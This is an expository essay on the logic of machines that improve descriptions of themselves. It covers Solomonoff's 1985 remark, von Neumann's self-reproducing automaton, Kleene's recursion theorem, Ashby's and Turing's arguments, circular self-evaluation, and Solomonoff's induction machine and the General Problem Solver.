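# Machines that improve a description of themselves: the logical worry and the early designs that avoided it

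## What it means for a machine to improve a description of itself

A self-improving machine is a computer system that changes its own program, or the data that guide its program, to do its work better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if the changed system is also better at making the next change. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, connect the idea with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a sufficiently capable machine might be the last invention people need to make. Some doubt whether the idea makes sense at all, because the system doing the improving seems to be the same system that is being improved.

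In a 1985 workshop paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff described a system that looks for a better version of its own store of knowledge after each problem it solves. He wrote that there may seem to be "some logical difficulty" in having a machine improve a description of part of itself, but answered that "we need not tell the machine that this is what it is doing". He added that the system had no way to obtain or use that information.

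Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American mathematician who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where artificial intelligence got its name. In 1960 he published algorithmic probability, a theory that gives a string of symbols a high probability if a short program can produce it. His wife, Grace Solomonoff (2026), recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he worked for most of his life without academic or industrial support. She says he called the 1985 meeting a "guerrilla workshop" because most of the field then preferred logic to probability. His remark was about a system that he had designed on paper but programmed very little of.

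Some people doubt that a machine can hold a full copy of itself, and others doubt that it can trust its own reasoning. The answer may resolve one doubt but not the other, so whether it is good enough depends on which one is at issue. But the phrase "a description of part of itself" needs explaining first.

### A program is also data

The program of a modern computer is stored in memory as a string of symbols, alongside the numbers it works on. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann explained the reasoning in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report for the US Army. A general-purpose machine has to store its instructions somewhere. If the designers encode the instructions as numbers, and the machine can somehow distinguish an instruction from a number, one memory can hold both. A separate unit, the control, fetches the instructions and carries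 them out.

A program can then change its own instructions, which Burks and colleagues wanted for routine tasks such as interpolating in a table of values. To interpolate, the program has to fetch the entries on either side of some number. It has usually just computed that number, so the programmer could not have specified the entries' location in advance. Instead, the program works out the location and inserts it into the instruction that fetches them.

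Designers differed in how far they let a program change itself. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) describes the 1945 plan for EDVAC, the machine that later computer builders took as their model. One bit in each word of its memory marked the word as instruction or data, and a write to an instruction could alter only the address in it. A program could turn "add the number in cell 12" into "add the number in cell 13", but never into "subtract". Later designs, including one from von Neumann's own group, dropped the restriction. New hardware then took over most of the address changes, so programmers had less and less use for this freedom, and they came to regard code that rewrites itself as bad practice. Operating systems still need to be able to overwrite program code in memory.

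Self-modification, a change that a system makes to its own program or to data that steer its program, was ordinary engineering by the late 1940s, and no paradox prevented it. But a programmer had planned each of those address changes, and none of them made the program better. A machine that improves itself has to find a change that nobody specified in advance, and it needs some way to tell that the change is an improvement.

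### A program that solves puzzles

Suppose a small program has four methods for solving puzzles: trial and error, working backwards from the goal, splitting the puzzle into parts, and converting the puzzle into one the program has solved before. The program tries the methods in the order a table lists them until one works. Each attempt takes a minute, and exactly one method works on each puzzle. After 80 puzzles, trial and error has solved 10, working backwards 10, splitting 20 and conversion 40. With the methods listed in that order, the 80 puzzles took 10×1 + 10×2 + 20×3 + 40×4 = 250 minutes.

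The program then writes out a different order for the table, calculates from its log how long the same 80 puzzles would have taken, and keeps the new order if the total is lower. With conversion first, then splitting, then the other two, the total is 40×1 + 20×2 + 10×3 + 10×4 = 150 minutes. The program replaces the old table with this one and goes on to puzzle 81. It will solve later puzzles faster if they resemble the first 80.

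Each order that the program writes out is a *candidate*, and going through candidates is a *search*. The program can try all 24 possible orders here, but any interesting case has far too many to try. The rule "keep the new table if the total is lower" is the *acceptance test*. The code that proposes and tests tables, which this program cannot alter, is its *fixed search procedure*.

The running program, its text and the table are three different things. The running program is a process, which might be on puzzle 37, halfway through its second method, with unfinished work in memory. The text describes the whole program, as a string of symbols that determines all of its behavior. The table describes only the part that sets the order of the methods. It is four lines long and contains no copy of the program, the search or itself. When the program compares two tables, it checks two short lists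 against a log. The same code would work on another program's table, so the program needs no information about which program the table belongs to. The table also doesn't change while the program is using it, because the search works on copies and the program keeps using the old table until the swap.

Unlike this program, Solomonoff's system treats finding a better table as one more problem to work on, and uses its current table to help. He called the table the guiding probability distribution. His last paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, includes improving this distribution among the problems that a later version could work on, "enabling the system to significantly improve itself".

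### Probability and code length

Solomonoff's table held probabilities instead of just an order, and his acceptance test measured bits instead of minutes. A standard result about codes links probabilities to bits. A good code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol with probability *p*, so symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take one, two and three bits respectively.

If the table gives each method a probability of 1/4, a log of which method solved each of the 80 puzzles takes 2 bits per puzzle, or 160 bits in all. The table that shortens the search gives 1/2 to conversion, 1/4 to splitting and 1/8 to each of the others, which also shortens the log to 40×1 + 20×2 + 20×3 = 140 bits.

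A fair count must include the bits needed to state the new table. There are twelve ways to assign those four numbers to four methods, so 4 bits are enough to specify the one the program chose, and the total of 144 bits is still less than 160. If the log had held only 8 puzzles in the same proportions, the record would have shrunk from 16 bits to 14, saving 2 bits but requiring 4 for the table. Comparing code lengths therefore guards against inferring a pattern from too little evidence, which the test by minutes does not.

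Solomonoff illustrated the point with a machine that learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". The machine can write the answer out as a 16-bit number. But it also has seven symbols, three that stand for the first three items on the line and four that stand for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, so it can write the answer as "first item, second item, add". If all seven symbols are equally probable, that string has probability 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/343 and takes about 8.4 bits. Over many such lines, the opening symbol is nearly always "first item", so its probability rises towards one and the number of bits needed to encode it falls towards zero. Compression here means finding a shorter code for a body of data in this way.

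He liked code length as a test because it gives a machine searching for regularities "a clear criterion for success". Any genuine regularity permits a shorter code, and a program can count bits. But the test only compares two codes, so it can't show that a code is the shortest possible. As Solomonoff observed, another ten minutes of searching might always reveal another regularity.

Shortening a solution's code can greatly reduce the time needed to find it. In his last paper, Solomonoff considered a solution that takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. A search that takes time in proportion to the testing time divided by the probability would need about 10¹⁰ seconds (more than three centuries) to reach it. If the code were half as long, the probability would rise to 10⁻⁸ and the search would take 100 seconds. These times are calculated, not measured, and the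 evidence that such a halving was achievable was weak. A text compressor had shrunk a file of program code by a factor of 6.33, but much of that came from abbreviating long function names, which does not speed up the search. Solomonoff guessed that the factor would still be more than two without those abbreviations, and perhaps as much as three.

### Three kinds of change

The puzzle program as it stands changes only the contents of its table. This is ordinary learning, the adjustment of parameters, and nearly all machine learning is of this kind. Training a neural network may change billions of numbers, but it does not change the rule for updating them.

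The program might instead change how it learns. Suppose it starts by shuffling the rows of the table at random, and later rewrites that routine to sort the methods by past successes, or to keep one table for number puzzles and another for word puzzles. Rewriting the routine doesn't solve any puzzles by itself, but it can make the next table better or let the program produce it sooner.

The program might also change the acceptance test. It could count only the last ten puzzles, weigh hard puzzles more heavily, or accept every table it sees. This is a different kind of change, because the test defines "better" inside the program. The program can't find out whether minutes are the right thing to count by counting minutes. And if a new test is judged only by itself, a test that accepts everything will pass.

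Recent writing usually distinguishes changes to what a system can do from changes to how it improves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement, and groups the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes as the "outer rules". *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly separates improving a capability under a fixed method from improving the method. It adds the sensible condition that the new method must govern later attempts, so a better sorting routine that the puzzle program never calls would not count.

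A system can have great freedom to change how it learns without being able to change how it is evaluated. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Hyperagents*. Each agent is one editable program with two parts: a task agent that solves the problems and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the researchers fixed the evaluation, the underlying language model, and the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on. They fixed that rule to isolate the effect of the agents' changes to themselves.

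Their results also show how to tell a change in the learning method from a change in the answers. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them produce graders for olympiad-level mathematics. The agents still did well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent, so what carried over was skill at making improvements. The researchers say this does not yet establish improvement that speeds itself up.

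### What to ask of any such machine

Three questions apply to every self-improving design: what may change, what stays fixed, and who or what judges a change. The second is the easiest to forget, because descriptions of these systems tend to focus on what improves. In the formula that Zhou and colleagues use for one round of improvement, the system changes from *A*ₜ to *A*ₜ₊₁, while the design settings, *D*, have no subscript because they stay fixed. Those settings include which resources the system modifies, who proposes the modifications, and the criterion for keeping them. These choices are separate, so two systems that both rewrite their own code may have little else in common.

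In the puzzle program, only the table can change, and improvement is measured in minutes. In Solomonoff's system, the probability distribution can change but the search algorithm cannot, and improvement is measured by the length of a code.

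## Four versions of the logical worry

Solomonoff mentioned the difficulty in one sentence and never explained what it was. At least four arguments fit his words. The first is that a machine's description of itself would have to contain itself. The second is that a machine's rules already determine everything it will do, so they cannot change. The third is that the part that does the improving would itself need something to improve it. The fourth is that the part being revised helps decide whether the revision is good.

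The arguments about containment, rules and improvers conclude that a machine cannot improve itself at all, but each fails at a different step. The argument about judgement has a weaker conclusion, that a machine's approval of its own changes may be worth little, and designers still have to deal with that problem.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised the standard abstract model of a computer, saw no obstacle. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he answered critics who held that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He replied that when a machine solves an equation, the equation is its subject matter, and that in this sense a machine "undoubtedly can be its own subject matter". He expected that in the near future a machine could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of a change to its own structure.

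### A description that has to contain itself

The containment argument runs as follows:

1. To improve itself, a machine needs a complete description of itself.
2. The machine has to store that description, so the description is part of the machine.
3. A complete description covers every part. It must therefore include a description of the description, a description of that, and so on without end.
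4. No finite machine can hold such a thing.

The opening premise is stronger than necessary. The puzzle program needed only its short table, and Solomonoff also wrote of a description of *part* of the machine. A machine that revises a description of only one part does not run into the endless series.

Even if a machine did need a complete description, the third step is weak, because it assumes that a description can cover a part only by describing it explicitly. John von Neumann found another way, which he explained in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts and asked whether it could build a copy of itself.

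His machine has three units and a tape. The builder, A, takes a tape that describes any machine X and assembles X from the loose parts, using up the tape. The copier, B, turns one tape into two identical ones. The control, C, has B duplicate the tape for X, has A build X from one copy, then attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. If the tape describes the whole machine, A+B+C, the result is another A+B+C with a copy of that tape attached, so the machine has reproduced itself.

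The tape describes the three units but not itself. It doesn't have to, because the machine uses the tape in two ways. It follows the tape as instructions to build X, and it copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, to give X a tape. Von Neumann denied that this was circular, since he had specified A, B and C to handle any X and only afterwards chose an X that includes them.

According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he also wanted the machines to do useful work that could become more complex as they evolved. So he added a fourth unit, D, which could be any machine, and added its description to the tape. If an accident alters the description of D, the offspring and all its descendants have a different D, but an accident to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

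### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene had already proved the general principle, in a theorem that Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, dates to 1938. Take any computable procedure *t* that works on two strings. Then there is a program R such that, for every input *w*,

R(*w*) = *t*(⟨R⟩, *w*),

where ⟨R⟩ is the text of R. Whatever can be computed from a program's text and an input, some program computes from its *own* text and that input. Nobody has to supply R with its text.

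In the simplest case, *t* ignores *w* and returns the text it was given, so R prints itself. The lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* contain an example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string named `s`, which is a template for the whole program with a gap, marked `%r`, where the template itself belongs. (The `\n` stands for a line break and the `%%` for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with the string itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output begins with `s = ` and the quoted template, which together form the program's first line. The rest of the template produces a line break and `print(s % s)`, the second line, so the output matches the program exactly.

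The stored string is shorter than the program and contains no copy of itself. The program uses the string once as a template and once as plain text to fill the template's gap, as von Neumann's machine both follows its tape and copies it. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019) describes the general recipe, in which a program contains a description of part of itself and code that prints both that description and the rest of the program.

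The proof of the full theorem extends the trick. R consists of a printer, a reconstructor and a worker. The printer only writes out the text of the other two parts. The reconstructor computes which program would print exactly that text. That program is the printer, so the reconstructor adds the printer's text at the front. The complete text of R is now in memory beside the input, and the worker runs *t* on both. No part of R needs to contain its own description, because the reconstructor can compute the printer's text from the printer's output. Moss's *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* gives explicit programs for the theorem that need no universal program and no scheme for encoding programs as data.

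This is a modest kind of self-knowledge. According to the course notes *A machine that prints its own description*, such a machine cannot see itself and only behaves as if it could. But that is enough to defeat the containment argument. Let *w* be a record of past work, and let *t* be any computable procedure that rewrites a program using such a record. By Kleene's theorem, some program applies *t* to its own text. The theorem does not guarantee that *t* is any good, since *t* could be "delete the second half". Programmers rarely need the theorem for this, because a program on an ordinary computer can usually open its own source file.

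### Successors that prove more

Someone might grant that a machine can copy itself and still doubt that it can make anything better than itself. Von Neumann found this doubt plausible. A machine that builds another needs a full description of it and the means to follow that description, so the builder ought to be the more complicated of the two. Yet living things descend from far simpler ancestors. He guessed that machines below a certain level of complication can make only simpler machines, while machines above it can make more complicated ones. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that von Neumann began studying self-replication because he was looking for machines that could pass this "complexity barrier". But von Neumann had no definition of complication, and he said that the claim would stay vague until someone found one.

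Machines are easier to compare by the theorems they prove, because one clearly outdoes another if it proves everything the other does and more. Later writers on automata credit the logician John Myhill with showing, in 1964, that a machine can have an endless line of successors, each outdoing its parent in this way. Standard facts of logic are enough to construct such a line.

A machine that lists the theorems that follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic can produce a stronger version of itself if it has one extra routine. The routine writes the arithmetical sentence which states that the machine's axioms never lead to a contradiction, adds that sentence to the axioms, and outputs a copy of the machine with the longer list. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this kind cannot prove that sentence if they are consistent, so the new machine proves something that the old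 one cannot. If the original axioms are true, each added sentence is also true, and the improvement can go on forever.

The doubt that a machine can make offspring better than itself is therefore mistaken as a general principle. The construction needs very little self-description, since the machine rewrites only its axiom list and copies everything else without reading it. But the routine that extends the list is the same in every generation. The millionth machine can prove more than the first but is no better at making a successor, so the series falls short of recursive self-improvement.

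### Rules that cannot change

Turing himself described the worry about changing rules, as a paradox that some readers might find in the idea of a learning machine. Learning seems to change the machine's rules. Yet those rules should determine how the machine will react whatever its history and whatever changes it has undergone, so they must already cover the learning and stay the same throughout.

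He accepted that the complete rules never change, but answered that the rules that learning changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

One of Turing's sketches shows how the two kinds of rule fit together. The machine stores sentences of different standing, such as conjectures, proved theorems and commands. Its builders give it one permanent rule, which is to carry out any command that becomes well established. If the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, it records that the teacher said so. It also stores as fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the command and starts the homework. Commands can also govern the machine's reasoning, such as a command to drop a method once a quicker one is known. Turing expected the machine to produce some of these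 commands itself, by generalizing from experience. The commands can all change while the rule for obeying them stays the same.

The constitutional parallel is loose, because the US Constitution provides for its own amendment. A computer has a more firmly fixed rule, which is that its hardware carries out whatever instructions the memory holds. But that rule leaves almost everything about the machine's behavior open, including how it learns.

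W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, drew a harsher conclusion. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that no machine changes its own organization, by which he meant the rule that takes its present state to its next state. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarizes the argument in a notebook page, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. If the rule depends on the system's current state, then the observer had the wrong rule to begin with, and the correct one, which takes the dependence into account, doesn't change. If an outside input changes the rule, then the system has not organized *itself*. And if the observer counts the source of the input as part of the system, the first case applies again.

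The puzzle program makes this concrete. Write *p* for its table and *s* for everything else in its memory. While the table stays the same, *s* changes by a rule that depends on the table, from *s* to *f*ₚ(*s*). A new table means a new rule. But the program also has a way of getting from the old table to the new one, which can be written as a function *g* of *s* and *p*. The whole state, the pair (*s*, *p*), then follows the single rule

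F(*s*, *p*) = (*f*ₚ(*s*), *g*(*s*, *p*)),

and F never changes. Anyone who watches only the puzzle solving sees the rules change, and anyone who watches the whole program sees nothing but a change of state.

Ashby allowed for the first point of view. Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* (2017) quotes him as writing that a machine S can appear to organize itself if it is coupled to another machine, and that S is then self-organizing only "within the whole". Ashby had built a device of this type, the homeostat, in which an upper level reset the connections of a lower level at random. Heinz von Foerster, another cyberneticist, argued that only an organism and its environment together organize themselves, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*. The puzzle program fits that description, because it can't find a better order until puzzles from outside have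 filled its log.

Ashby's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on his definition of "organization." If the word means the complete rule for everything a system will ever do, then nothing that follows a rule can change its organization, not even a machine that becomes a thousand times better at its job. Shalizi doubts that this is what most people mean by self-organization. Ashby and Turing agree that something stays constant while something else varies. Ashby's argument does not establish how much of the machine is fixed and how much can change, which is what a designer wants to know.

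### The regress of improvers

Berrisford takes a stronger lesson from Ashby than Ashby's argument supports: to reorganize a system, one needs a distinct process, or "meta system". This process takes in the description of the present system, turns it into a new description, and has a machine put the new one into effect. The obvious next question is where improvements to the meta system come from. Spelled out, the regress has three premises:

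1. A part of a machine gets better only if something improves it.
2. Whatever improves a part is distinct from that part.
3. Every improver has to get better too.

The machine then needs an improver for its improver, another for that one, and so on, but a finite machine cannot contain infinitely many improvers. The conclusion depends on all three premises, and a designer can reject either of the last two.

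A designer who doesn't require every improver to get better can stop at a fixed level. In the puzzle program, a search improves a table, and nothing improves the search. Evolution is similar, because mutation and selection didn't have to be improved before they could produce complicated animals. Turing planned to build an intelligent machine in much the same way, without requiring anyone to improve the experimenter. The experimenter would write a program that simulated a child's mind, teach it, see how well it learned, then try a different one. Turing compared the structure of the child program to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

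The regress was supposed to show that a machine could not improve itself at all. One possible defense of the demand is that improvement will gradually stop unless the improver improves too. That could well be true of some machines, but it would only limit how far they can improve.

The other way out is to drop the premise that the improver is distinct and let one level act on itself. Berrisford's own example suggests this. Two tennis players can stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again, so the same people play and make the rules at different times. Programs can do the same. In the hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues built, a meta agent rewrites the program that contains it. Version 7 of such a program edits a copy of its own text to produce version 8, which then does the same. This series may have no end either, but it runs forward in time. Each version needs only the one before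 it, and a programmer writes version 1.

Editing the improver carries a risk that editing a table doesn't, because a bad edit may leave a version that can no longer make edits, including the one that would repair it. Von Neumann's machine had a similar weakness. An accident in the description of D changed the product, while an accident in the description of the builder, the copier or the control usually ended the line of descent. Keeping the earlier versions of an improver is a sensible precaution.

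### Circular judgement

A small change to the puzzle program shows that the worry about judgement can arise without an infinite series. Suppose the program has only two methods. Of 80 puzzles, trial and error can solve 48 and conversion can solve 64. At least one method works on every puzzle, so both work on 32. Each attempt still takes a minute, and the program stops at the first success and logs the method that worked.

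With trial and error listed first, the program logs 48 successes for trial and error and 32 for conversion, and the 80 puzzles take 48×1 + 32×2 = 112 minutes. From this log, it calculates that putting conversion first would take 32×1 + 48×2 = 128 minutes, so it keeps the old order. But conversion would have solved 64 of the puzzles at the first attempt, for a total of 64×1 + 16×2 = 96 minutes, so the program has rejected a change that would have saved 16 minutes.

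The program's log was accurate, its arithmetic was correct and its acceptance test was fixed, but the table decided which method ran first, and so which successes entered the log. If conversion had been first from the start, the log would have shown 64 successes for conversion and 16 for trial and error, and the program would have kept that order instead. Either table wins when the program judges it by evidence collected while using that table.

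In its general form, the argument is that a self-improving machine keeps a change if its evaluation favors the change, but the evaluation may depend on the part being changed. That part may affect which candidates the machine considers, what evidence it gathers or how it scores the results. If the part is faulty, the fault can distort the evaluation that should expose it, and a favorable result is then poor evidence that the change is an improvement.

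This conclusion is weaker than the others because it does not rule out self-improvement. A machine that judges badly might still improve by luck, and one whose judgment is partly circular might improve quite reliably. The replies to the other arguments work by showing a machine that rewrites itself, but for the same reason, such a machine would not refute this argument.

Those replies don't help here. Kleene's theorem gives a machine its own text, but the machine may not be able to tell from that text whether a revision is good. Keller uses a program that reads its own text to prove a limit of this kind. If some procedure H could always determine whether a given program accepts a given input, we could write a program that obtains its own text, runs H on that text and its input, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H exists. A machine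 can therefore have its full text and still lack a general method for predicting even whether a revised version will accept an input. It may still find a proof that a particular revision is good, but it then relies on the reasoning that produced the proof, and Löb's theorem limits how far a system can prove that its own reasoning is sound.

Turing's distinction between constant and changing rules doesn't remove the problem either, since the two-method program followed constant rules throughout and still went wrong. Stopping the regress at a fixed level leaves that level's standards unexamined, and letting a level act on itself gives the part under revision more influence over its own evaluation. Berrisford notes that a process which changes a system from bad to good needs some standard of better and worse. Turing had the teacher or experimenter supply it, although he allowed that "some other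 criterion" might do.

The line of theorem provers shows how much depends on that criterion, because the test "proves more than its parent" can accept a machine whose theorems are worthless. Suppose the first machine starts from the usual axioms plus one false sentence, which states that the usual axioms lead to a contradiction. If the usual axioms are consistent, so is this enlarged list, again by Gödel's theorem. Yet the enlarged list implies that it is itself inconsistent. When the routine adds the sentence that the list is consistent, the successor's axioms contradict each other, so every sentence follows from them. The successor therefore proves far more than its parent, and the test accepts it with the highest possible score.

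Designers can reduce the circularity by collecting evidence that is not influenced by the part under revision. The puzzle program could run both methods on every tenth puzzle, regardless of the table. This would take some extra minutes, but it would show how often conversion succeeds on puzzles that trial and error also solves.

Solomonoff kept the test of a new probability distribution separate from the search for it. At first a human operator may have to do the compression that updates the distribution guiding the search. Once the distribution holds enough relevant information, it guides the search for its own replacement. A poor distribution can then give a good replacement so little search time that the machine never reaches it. But it can't make a long code count as short, because the number of bits in a code does not depend on how the machine found it. Solomonoff also kept the choice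 of criterion out of the search, writing that devising a good measure of how well a theory fits the data was not itself part of the optimization problem. The machine takes the measure as given, so it can't check whether a distribution that yields shorter codes will also help it solve the next problem sooner.

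## Two proposals of the 1950s: Solomonoff's induction machine and the General Problem Solver

Almost thirty years before his remark about a logical difficulty, Solomonoff (1956) described a program that learns arithmetic from worked examples, and argued that a fuller version could work on the problem of improving itself. He wrote the report, *An Inductive Inference Machine*, during the Dartmouth workshop and passed it around there. The Institute of Radio Engineers printed a much shorter version in 1957, but the full text stayed unpublished until 2026.

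In 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon made a more specific proposal about the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program that solves problems by looking for differences between the current situation and the goal. They proposed that GPS should search for a better set of differences to look for.

### Building patterns from useful patterns

Solomonoff's machine works on grids of symbols, seven squares by ten. A trainer shows it correctly worked examples, then a grid with a blank to fill. One of the operations it has to learn, marked "~", reverses every digit of the upper row:

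```
~ 1 0 0 1
  0 1 1 0
```

Another, marked "=", copies the upper row into the lower one.

The machine predicts with small patterns in which one square is the prediction, such as "below a 1 there is another 1". It uses a pattern until an example contradicts it. Checking a pattern against the stored examples is routine, but finding patterns worth checking is hard, so the machine assembles new ones from parts that have been useful before. It combines pieces, which are smaller patterns or single symbols, using a layout that fixes where they go relative to one another.

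The tenth of Solomonoff's twenty sample problems shows how this works. The machine has seen five grids that copy and four that reverse, and now gets this one:

```
~ ? 1 1
  1 0 0
```

Copying puts a 1 below a 1 and reversing puts a 0 there, so every two-symbol pattern that fits the blank now has a counterexample in the examples. The machine then tries three-symbol patterns and finds one that fits and has no counterexample: a "~" directly to the left of a 0 that stands above a 1. It correctly answers 0. It had made that pattern from two pieces, the "~" and the column "0 above 1", using a layout that puts them side by side. The success raises the scores of both the pair of pieces and the layout.

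Two problems later the blank is further from the "~":

```
~ 1 ? 0 1
  0 1 1 0
```

No compact three-symbol pattern works here. The machine tries layouts close to the one that was just useful, including one that leaves an empty square between the pieces. With the same two pieces, this layout gives a pattern that correctly predicts 0.

### Scoring the parts

Solomonoff called the score a *utility*. For a pattern without counterexamples, it is roughly the share of all blanks so far to which the pattern applied. A new pattern has no record, so the machine first estimates its utility from the utilities of its layout and pieces, and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in:

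U = (C + W·U₀) / (τ + W)

Here U₀ is the estimate, W is its weight, τ is the number of blanks so far, and C is the number to which the pattern applied. If U₀ is 0.3 and W is 10, the utility is 0.3 before any blanks arrive. After 40 blanks, if the pattern applied to 20 of them, the utility is (20 + 3)/50 = 0.46, close to the observed rate of 0.5.

A layout makes no predictions by itself, so it needs a different kind of score. The machine chooses utilities for layouts and pieces that, when combined, come as close as possible to the utilities of the patterns made from them, so a layout's score measures how good it is for making patterns. Solomonoff first combined the two scores with a weighted sum, then argued in an appendix for a product, because a sum makes anything built with a good layout look promising. With weights of one half, a layout scoring 0.9 and a useless set of pieces scoring 0.01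 get 0.455 from the sum but 0.009 from the product.

Solomonoff's machine counts every blank to which a stored pattern applied, whereas the two-method puzzle program logged only the method that had worked first. The trainer's answers also do not depend on the machine's predictions. But the machine cannot score a pattern it never builds, and it uses the current utilities to choose which patterns to build.

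The patterns it settles on may not be the ones the trainer had in mind. A later problem again uses reversal:

```
~ 0 0 1 1
  1 1 ? 0
```

Solomonoff wanted the machine to connect the "~" with the reversed column. Instead it finds a simpler pattern, in which two neighboring columns both have 1 above 0, and answers correctly without using the "~". He expected it to keep taking such shortcuts until it met problems they could not solve, so what it learns depends heavily on which problems the trainer presents and in what order. In his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT mathematician Marvin Minsky called Solomonoff's work "overly cryptic" but thought that nobody had considered this dependence more thoroughly.

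Rewarding the parts of whatever succeeds can also slow the search for a solution. Minsky described a program by Richard Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs and, after a success, made the same instructions likelier to appear in the same places. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together. Solomonoff's machine does credit larger pieces, such as a whole column, which may be an advantage. But he worked out its behavior on paper, so there was no run to compare with Friedberg's. He also conceded that its search was exhaustive and not very efficient, and in a 1980 note he recalled that the model's serious difficulties were in how it evaluated utility.

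### Tools made of the same material as the products

Solomonoff nevertheless called the machine "particularly adapted to work on the problem of improving itself". His main reason was that the rules for making new abstractions (the patterns, layouts and lists of pieces that the machine builds up) are in many cases identical to the abstractions themselves. He added that this holds only in an extended version of the machine.

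In the simple version, a list of pieces can contain only patterns. The extended version also lets a list contain layouts, sets of layouts or patterns, and other lists. The machine can then apply the same operations to its tools as to its products. Solomonoff's fuller set of operations already allows this in a limited way, since one layout can arrange copies of another. For example, if the layout that places two copies of a thing side by side is applied to itself, the result is a layout that places four copies in a row.

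He gave no example of a complete rule treated this way, but his definitions allow one. In the reversal problem, the machine went from the layout "side by side" to the layout "one square apart". The extended machine could store that step as a pair, with the old layout first. A set of such pairs amounts to a rule for making layouts. It is also an ordinary set of lists, so the machine could combine it with other sets and perhaps score it by how useful the patterns it eventually produced were. A rule that kept leading to good patterns would then get more use. The programmer would still have to write the part of the program that reads the pairs as a rule and carries it out.

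Solomonoff's other reason concerned how the machine would judge a change to its own methods. The simple machine discards a pattern after one counterexample, so a single misprint in the training examples could destroy much of its ability to predict. He planned a version that would answer with probabilities instead, and thought it "readily adaptable" to modifying its own methods of prediction, because whether a new method works is also a question of probability. Suppose the old method gets 70 answers out of 100 right and a new one gets 80. Comparing their success rates would favor the new method, while a rule that rejects anything with a counterexample would throw out both.

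The extended machine can form sets of sets, and sets of those, and logicians knew that careless use of such sets leads to contradictions. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it is not. Bertrand Russell had blocked these cases with a system of rules called the theory of types. Solomonoff thought his machine would probably not need such a system, because the operations that form paradoxical sets tend to be of little value in prediction, and a statistical machine would avoid them as it would any other useless construction. He did not prove this, and he accepted that operations that usually help might occasionally be of little value.

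Solomonoff's machine can change its stock of patterns, layouts and lists, all their utilities, and even the weights in the formula that estimates a new pattern's utility from its parts. In the simplified version, the definition of utility, the order in which the machine applies its rules, and five operations for making new parts from old ones stay fixed. The extended version would let the machine change some of these operations, but Solomonoff did not work out a case in which it improves one.

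### Means-ends analysis

Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They presented GPS at a Unesco conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month. GPS grew out of an earlier program that proved theorems in logic, and they designed it to imitate how students solved logic problems while thinking aloud.

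GPS can work on any problem stated in terms of *objects* and *operators*. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules of inference.

The General Problem Solver's main method is means-ends analysis. For example, a parent wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't start, so the difference is now between a dead car and a working one, and a new battery would reduce that. The parent keeps asking what the difference is and what would reduce it, and each answer may create a smaller problem of the same kind.

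GPS does this with three types of goal, and pursuing one type can create a goal of another. To transform one object into another, it compares them, finds a difference and creates a goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it looks up an operator in a table that lists the operators known to affect each difference. To apply the operator, it may first have to transform the object into a form that the operator accepts, which is a goal of the first type.

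Minsky worked through a short example. From "S and (not-P implies Q)", GPS has to derive "(Q or P) and S".

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds S on different sides of "and". Under "change position", the table lists the rule that "A and B" equals "B and A". Applying it gives "(not-P implies Q) and S".
2. The next difference is inside the parentheses, where one expression has "implies" and the other has "or". Under "change connective", the table lists the rule that "not-A implies B" equals "A or B". The result is "(P or Q) and S".
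3. P and Q are still in the wrong order. Another position rule, that "A or B" equals "B or A", gives "(Q or P) and S".

The trace in Computers and Automation, for a nearly identical problem, also includes a false start. To remove the difference in connectives, GPS first tries a rule that converts between "or" and "and". That rule does not accept an expression with "implies", so GPS would first have to change the connective, which is already its goal. It rejects this new goal as no easier than the old one and goes on to the next rule in the table. The search for the three-step derivation involves sixteen goals.

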